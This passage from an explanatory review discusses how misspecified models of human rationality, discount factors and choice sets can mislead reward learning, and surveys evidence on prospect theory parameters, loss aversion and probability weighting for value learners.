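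A wrong discount factor causes similar trouble. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner could add 910 to the reward for starting a detour and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. At 0.91 these changes cancel out, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. At the person's real discount factor, 0.90 × 1,000 is only 900, so the changes add 10 to the value of the detour, which may be enough to make a bad detour look good.

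Skalse and Abate prove that these problems arise for almost any model of behaviour, however close the assumed probability or discount factor is to the true one. Even then, the inferred reward function can be at least about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function is. A learner with an exactly correct model has the same problem if it must act in an environment with different probabilities, because reward functions that were equivalent in the first environment may be opposites in the second.

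They also show that a complete reversal of values can change behaviour very little. At β = 1, a person who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, while a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time.

### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues' guarantee depends on assumptions that exclude these examples. In the example with outcomes A and B, two very different reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, but Hong and colleagues assume there is only one best fit. Their assumption of strong log-concavity also rules out ties, because a curve that always bends downwards can have only one peak.

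The two approaches also give the learner different amounts of freedom. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld, the learner could change only the reward at the goal, so it could not propose large rewards and penalties that cancel out. In Skalse and Abate's main theorems, the learner can assign any reward to any step. They acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid their negative results, as long as the true one is still included.

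Skalse and Abate's definition is also a worst-case one, so a single bad reward function is enough to make a model fail. A learner that prefers simple explanations would probably score both outcomes at 1 instead of choosing 99 and −101. Their theorems therefore rule out certain guarantees about a learner, but don't estimate how often it will go wrong.

Which result matters more in practice probably depends on how the designer represents rewards. The robot in Tung and colleagues' simulations had only five features to weigh, which is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, while a large neural network that can assign almost any reward to any situation is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Even in the favourable setting, a good estimate of θ does not guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments would amplify small errors in the reward, so they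 do not try to limit the learner's regret.

### Mistakes about the available options

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches the eye. The shopper never notices the larger, cheaper packet beside it. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

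Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of mistake in four gridworlds. They gave the simulated person one set of possible routes and let the learner assume another. They then compared the learner's performance with how well it would have done if it had known the real options. In every category of mistake, the median loss was zero, because the learner usually learned an equally good policy.

A few cases were much worse. The worst were those in which the learner wrongly assumed that the best route was available, and so that the person had rejected it, while also overlooking some routes that were available. The person's choice could then look like the worst option, which led the learner to infer the opposite of the person's values.

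In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so chose a long one that crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered a lava-free route that ended elsewhere, and it inferred the person's values very inaccurately.

A learner's mistakes about which options a person considered can also cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the set the learner assumes, and if the learner is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. There is no reason to expect this balance when people regularly overlook the same kind of option. For example, a household might choose an insurance policy with a low deductible because the website displayed it first. A learner that assumes the household compared every policy would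 attribute the choice to a fear of losses.

### What this means for loss aversion and probability weighting

None of these theorems is specifically about a wrong value of lambda or a wrong probability-weighting curve. In their November 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate list prospect theory as a subject for future work. Hong and colleagues' result for false beliefs comes close, but it assumes that the distorted probabilities are the same whatever the person values, whereas the decision weights in cumulative prospect theory depend on how the person ranks the outcomes. The general theorems still apply to any behaviour that meets their conditions, so we can infer some consequences for risk.

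Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a learner assuming noisy rationality can be sure of finding the best policies only if the person usually takes the best action. Someone who values every dollar equally but usually refuses a coin flip that pays $200 or costs $100 fails this condition, because the flip gains $50 on average.

A learner that allows for loss aversion but gets lambda slightly wrong should often do little harm. Suppose a coin flip pays a prize on heads and costs $100 on tails. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, a person with a lambda of 2.25 is indifferent to taking the bet when the prize is worth $225 to them. A learner that assumes a lambda of 2 will estimate the prize's value at $200, which is 11% too low. A learner that ignores loss aversion will estimate it at $100.

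By the stricter standard, however, no error in lambda is small enough. Suppose the learner assumes lambda is 2.20 when it is really 2.25, and the coin flip wins $101 or loses $100. To explain the person's reluctance, the learner infers that losing the $100 is as bad as losing $102.27. It then counts the flip as slightly unfavourable on average, when the flip is slightly favourable. If this flip were the only decision, the learner would rank the policies in reverse order and the STARC distance would be 1, even though refusing the flip costs the person only 50 cents on average.

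Errors in the weighting curve are more dangerous because they can be small for common odds and large for rare events. Suppose a person follows the 1992 curve for losses, with an exponent of 0.69, but the learner assumes the exponent for gains, 0.61. The person values every dollar equally and faces a risk of losing $10,000. The learner infers the size of the loss from what the person would pay to avoid the risk.

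| Chance of the loss | Person would pay | Loss the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,540 | $10,800 |
| 0.1% | $84 | $5,800 |

The learner's estimate is 8% too high with even odds but 42% too low with the rare loss. A learner that sees mostly even bets could predict nearly all of the person's choices and still seriously underestimate how bad an accident would be.

Hong and colleagues' guarantee is also much weaker for rare events. When a noisily rational learner infers the size of a loss from such choices, c is proportional to the square of the loss's probability. It is 250,000 times smaller for a 0.1% risk than for a 50% risk if the person is equally undecided about both, so the same divergence allows an error 500 times as large. A designer who wants an assistant to handle serious accidents well should therefore test its model of the user on rare risks, even if very few of the choices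 it observes involve them.

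## How well prospect theory describes people

The standard parameters of cumulative prospect theory come from 25 graduate students. If these parameters describe other people inaccurately, a value learner that uses them to model people will make the same errors. Researchers have since repeated the original questions in many countries, pooled hundreds of parameter estimates and used machine learning to look for better theories. These results help show whether a value learner can use one set of parameters for everyone, needs different sets for different people or situations, or should use another model.

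### The original questions in 19 countries

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, updating only the amounts and currencies. Sixteen of the 17 questions had a clear majority answer in 1979, and 15 of those had the same majority answer when all 19 countries were combined.

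The case for prospect theory depends on comparing answers to pairs of questions, as in Allais's problem. Of the 13 comparisons in the original 1979 paper, 12 replicated. People gave extra weight to certainty and overweighted small probabilities in every country. The reflection effect, in which people are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses, was less reliable, and one comparison testing it replicated in only 16% of countries. Most effects were also smaller than in the original paper.

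Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory can account for 91% of people's pairs of answers and expected utility for 44%. Part of that gap arises because prospect theory permits more combinations of answers. Each pair of questions has four possible combinations, and the researchers classified three as consistent with prospect theory and two as consistent with expected utility. Random answers would therefore fit prospect theory 75% of the time. The better evidence for prospect theory is that 47% of the pairs showed the one combination that only it permits, when guessing would produce 25%.

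These are patterns in groups, and few individuals show all of them. An earlier study by Millroth and colleagues looked for nine of the theory's patterns and found that people most often showed two, and nobody showed all nine. In a similar count by Ruggeri and colleagues, people most often showed five. Prospect theory is therefore a better starting assumption about a new user than expected utility, but a learner should be designed to handle many users whose choices don't fit it. Demographics can't be used to identify those users in advance, because no characteristic such as age or gender consistently predicted people's choices.

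### How large loss aversion is

The replication did not measure lambda, the loss-aversion factor. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of lambda from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That range excludes both 1 (no loss aversion) and the 1992 figure of 2.25.

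The spread of loss-aversion estimates matters more to a learner than their mean. In Brown and colleagues' 2021 working paper, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.34 to 2.38, and the extremes were 0.04 and 23.46. Some of this spread is measurement error, but their statistical model implies that the true averages behind different papers also vary, with about nine in ten falling between 1.0 and 3.3. If we ignore curvature and probability weighting, a person at the bottom of that range would accept a coin flip that loses $100 on tails if it paid just over $100 on heads, and a person at the top would want $330. Recorded study features, such as the type of participant and the kind of reward, explained only 14.4% of the variation.

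A few very loss-averse people also pull the averages up. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median of their participants' lambdas, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A learner's first guess about a typical user should therefore start from the median. The learner should also allow for users with a lambda below 1, since Chapman and colleagues found in 2024 that about a quarter of people in college-age laboratory samples give gains more weight than losses.

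Estimates of lambda also depend on the method of analysis. Walasek and colleagues fitted the same version of prospect theory to the raw data from 17 published articles and got an average lambda of only 1.31. A preference among journals for large effects might partly explain the higher figure from Brown and colleagues, but Brown and colleagues found only weak signs of this. Unpublished papers reported lambdas about 0.27 lower than published ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

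### Whether losses count for more at all

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general feature of people's choices. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, tend to affect people more than gains do. They recommend studying when losses matter more and when gains do.

In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) say that conclusion is overstated, although they agree that loss aversion is less universal than people usually assume. They point out that people refuse risky bets that are highly favourable on average, which is hard to explain if losses and gains count equally. Another reply in the same exchange defends reference points but not loss aversion, on the grounds that a reference point can make people more sensitive to changes in both directions.

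People may also refuse a bet because they prefer to leave things as they are, since refusing usually means doing nothing. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that their replication cannot distinguish this preference from loss aversion. A learner could test for the preference by offering the person a choice between two new options, such as a gift of $5 and the coin flip, so that neither amounts to doing nothing. If the person still avoids the flip when it is clearly favourable, inertia is a less likely explanation.

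The critics give good reasons not to treat lambda as a fixed trait, though they have not shown that it is 1 for everyone. A learner that finds someone loss-averse about money should not assume the same lambda for their time, their possessions or very small bets.

### Rare events learned from experience

In the studies by Ruggeri and colleagues and by Tversky and Kahneman, people read the probabilities before choosing. Drivers and cooks usually have to learn the odds from experience. People who learn this way often choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, which is the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. Psychologists call this difference in choices the description-experience gap. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) notes that many studies of choices from experience have found an S-shaped weighting curve, which underweights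 small probabilities and overweights large ones.

Limited experience is one likely reason. Someone who tries an option 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome that happens 1% of the time.

Using the wrong probability weighting curve can be worse than using none. Suppose a driver faces a 1% risk of an accident that would cost $1,000, but has never had one and treats the risk as 0.2%. If the driver values every dollar equally, they will pay up to $2 to avoid the risk. A learner that assumes the driver judges the risk accurately will infer that the accident is as bad as losing $200. A learner that applies the 1992 curve for losses will assume that the driver treats 1% as almost 4%, and will infer that the accident is only as bad as losing $50. The choice of curve should therefore depend on how the person found out about the risk. For example, the simulated robots in earlier sections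 that move among pedestrians use parameters from described gambles, but real pedestrians mostly learn about collisions from experience.

Loss aversion may not change in the same way. In *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion*, Busch and Pachur (2024) reanalysed the available data and found no credible difference in lambda between choices from description and choices from experience. But few of the studies had used gambles with both gains and losses, so the reanalysis could have missed a difference.

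### The same patterns without any risk

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether the patterns have anything to do with risk. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes. For this set, the average is $22.50 for certain, so no attitude to risk can justify any other valuation of the mirror.

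People still undervalued mirrors like this one and overvalued those in which only a few boxes held money. The errors were about as large as in the lotteries. People showed signs of loss aversion even in mirrors where they could not lose money at the relevant point, and those who showed a pattern strongly in mirrors also tended to show it strongly in lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk consists of mistakes people make when an option is hard to evaluate.

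Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, blame a confusing experiment instead. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of mirrors was close to the correct amount, and the median valuation of lotteries followed prospect theory. A post about the comment, on the research-methods blog Data Colada, adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25. The figure was about 3% in earlier experiments.

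The post also explains how confusion can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose participants answer on a scale from $0 to $25, and a fifth of them answer at random, averaging $12.50. If everyone else gives the correct value, the average answer will be $4.50 instead of $2.50 for a 10% chance of $25, and $20.50 instead of $22.50 for a 90% chance. The first average implies a weight of 0.18 for a 10% chance, almost exactly what the 1992 curve for gains gives, although nobody in the example distorts probabilities.

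In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea responds that the patterns still appear in the error-free group's means for mirrors, and that the median summarises these data poorly. This only partly answers the objection, because random answers distort means more than medians. Oprea also reports statistical tests that do not depend on the mean, which are harder to dismiss. In a shorter reply to the blog post, Oprea denies that the original paper rejects prospect theory as a description of behaviour, so the disagreement is about what the theory describes.

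A newer experiment by George Wu avoids the problem with scales by having people choose between two options, so random answers push the results towards an even split. According to the Data Colada post, people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, and took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones only when the options were lotteries. But just half of them took a 10% chance, so the results do not fit prospect theory perfectly either.

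A learner that estimates a weighting curve from valuations on a scale should allow for some random answers, or it will mistake confusion for an attitude to risk. If Oprea is even partly right, the curve should also become straighter as options become easier to evaluate. Imai and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider, in which people's usual distortion of probabilities disappeared when they saw sample outcomes from gambles whose odds they already knew. An assistant could also show users sample outcomes before treating their answers as evidence of what they want.

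### Searching for a better theory

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each problem was a choice between two gambles, and participants received the outcome of one of the gambles they chose. The researchers then trained neural networks that were constrained by the assumptions of a particular theory but could learn any curves the theory allowed. They tested the networks on about 1,000 problems held back from training.

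| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned value and weighting curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.8% |

By this measure, replacing expected utility with prospect theory corrects about 9 predictions in every 1,000, and replacing prospect theory with the unrestricted network corrects another 25. Even so, none of the 21 other published theories in the comparison did better than prospect theory. The 1992 cumulative version did better than a simpler version on as much data as earlier experiments had, but slightly worse on the full dataset.

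Prospect theory's main weakness turned out to be that it values each gamble separately. The unrestricted network did better because it could represent how one gamble affects people's view of the other. To study this effect, Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories model. It blends two value curves, one loss-averse and one that treats gains and losses alike, and two weighting curves, one that overweights small probabilities and one that leaves them nearly unchanged. The blend depends on both gambles, especially on their largest and smallest outcomes and how much the outcomes vary. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model uses a fixed error rate instead of doing this calculation.

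The same person may therefore be loss-averse in one choice and not in the next when only the options have changed. A learner with a single lambda for each user would average the two, and would predict badly if the next choice resembled only one of them.

Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants. Its mean squared error on these participants' new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory. This suggests that a learner that has seen only a few of a user's choices could start from a model trained on thousands of other people's choices and adjust it to the user, instead of fitting a complex model from scratch.

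The mixture model is more accurate, but it makes people's values harder to infer. Under prospect theory, an outcome has one value once the reference point is fixed, whereas in the mixture model the value of winning $100 depends on what else is on offer. Unlike Centaur, the mixture model contains curves that a learner could interpret as values, but it has two of them, and the learner cannot tell from people's choices which one an assistant should follow.

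### Whether a person's parameters stay the same

Imai and colleagues pooled 812 sets of estimates for the other parts of the theory, from 166 papers and about 52,000 participants. The general shape of the weighting curve is reliable. They estimate a 99.2% probability that people in a new study of described gambles will respond too weakly to changes in probability. The parameter values are much less certain. Their average exponent for gains is about 0.67, which bends the value curve more than the 1992 figure of 0.88. At 0.67, winning $200 is worth 1.59 times as much as winning $100, instead of 1.84 times. Even after they accounted for many features of the studies, almost 80% of the variation in sensitivity to probabilities remained unexplained.

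The best predictor of the estimates was how researchers asked the questions. Studies that had people work down a list of choices found less curvature in the value function and less sensitivity to probabilities than studies that offered one pair of gambles at a time. The later version of the paper, *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, describes this as a systematic violation of procedure invariance, the assumption that a person's preferences do not depend on how they are measured. The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the method caused the differences. It is still a reason for a learner to estimate parameters from the kind of choice it will later interpret.

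Smaller changes in a situation also affect people's choices. Query theory explains framing effects by the order in which people think of reasons for and against an option. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing this order reduced the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. An assistant that asks about risks before benefits may therefore reach different conclusions about its user than one that asks about benefits first.

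How often people decide also affects how much risk they take. Investors tend to be more cautious when they evaluate their results frequently, but researchers had not known whether this was because they saw more losses or because they had more chances to change their minds. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) varied the two separately in two experiments and found that more frequent decisions caused the caution. In the earlier example of 100 coin flips, asking the user to approve the whole series at once might reduce their caution more than hiding the individual results. A learner that measured lambda from single flips would overestimate the user's reluctance to accept the series.

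A person's answers vary randomly, which limits what a learner can conclude from any one of them. If the correlation of 0.55 between repeated valuations by the students Tversky and Kahneman tested is typical, roughly 45% of the variation in single answers is noise. Suppose people value a gamble at $14 on average and a new user values it at $24. The best estimate of the user's average answer is then about $19.50. If the user valued the gamble four times and averaged $24, the estimate would rise to about $22.30. A learner can therefore start with parameters for the whole population and move towards personal ones as it collects more answers, provided those answers concern similar choices.
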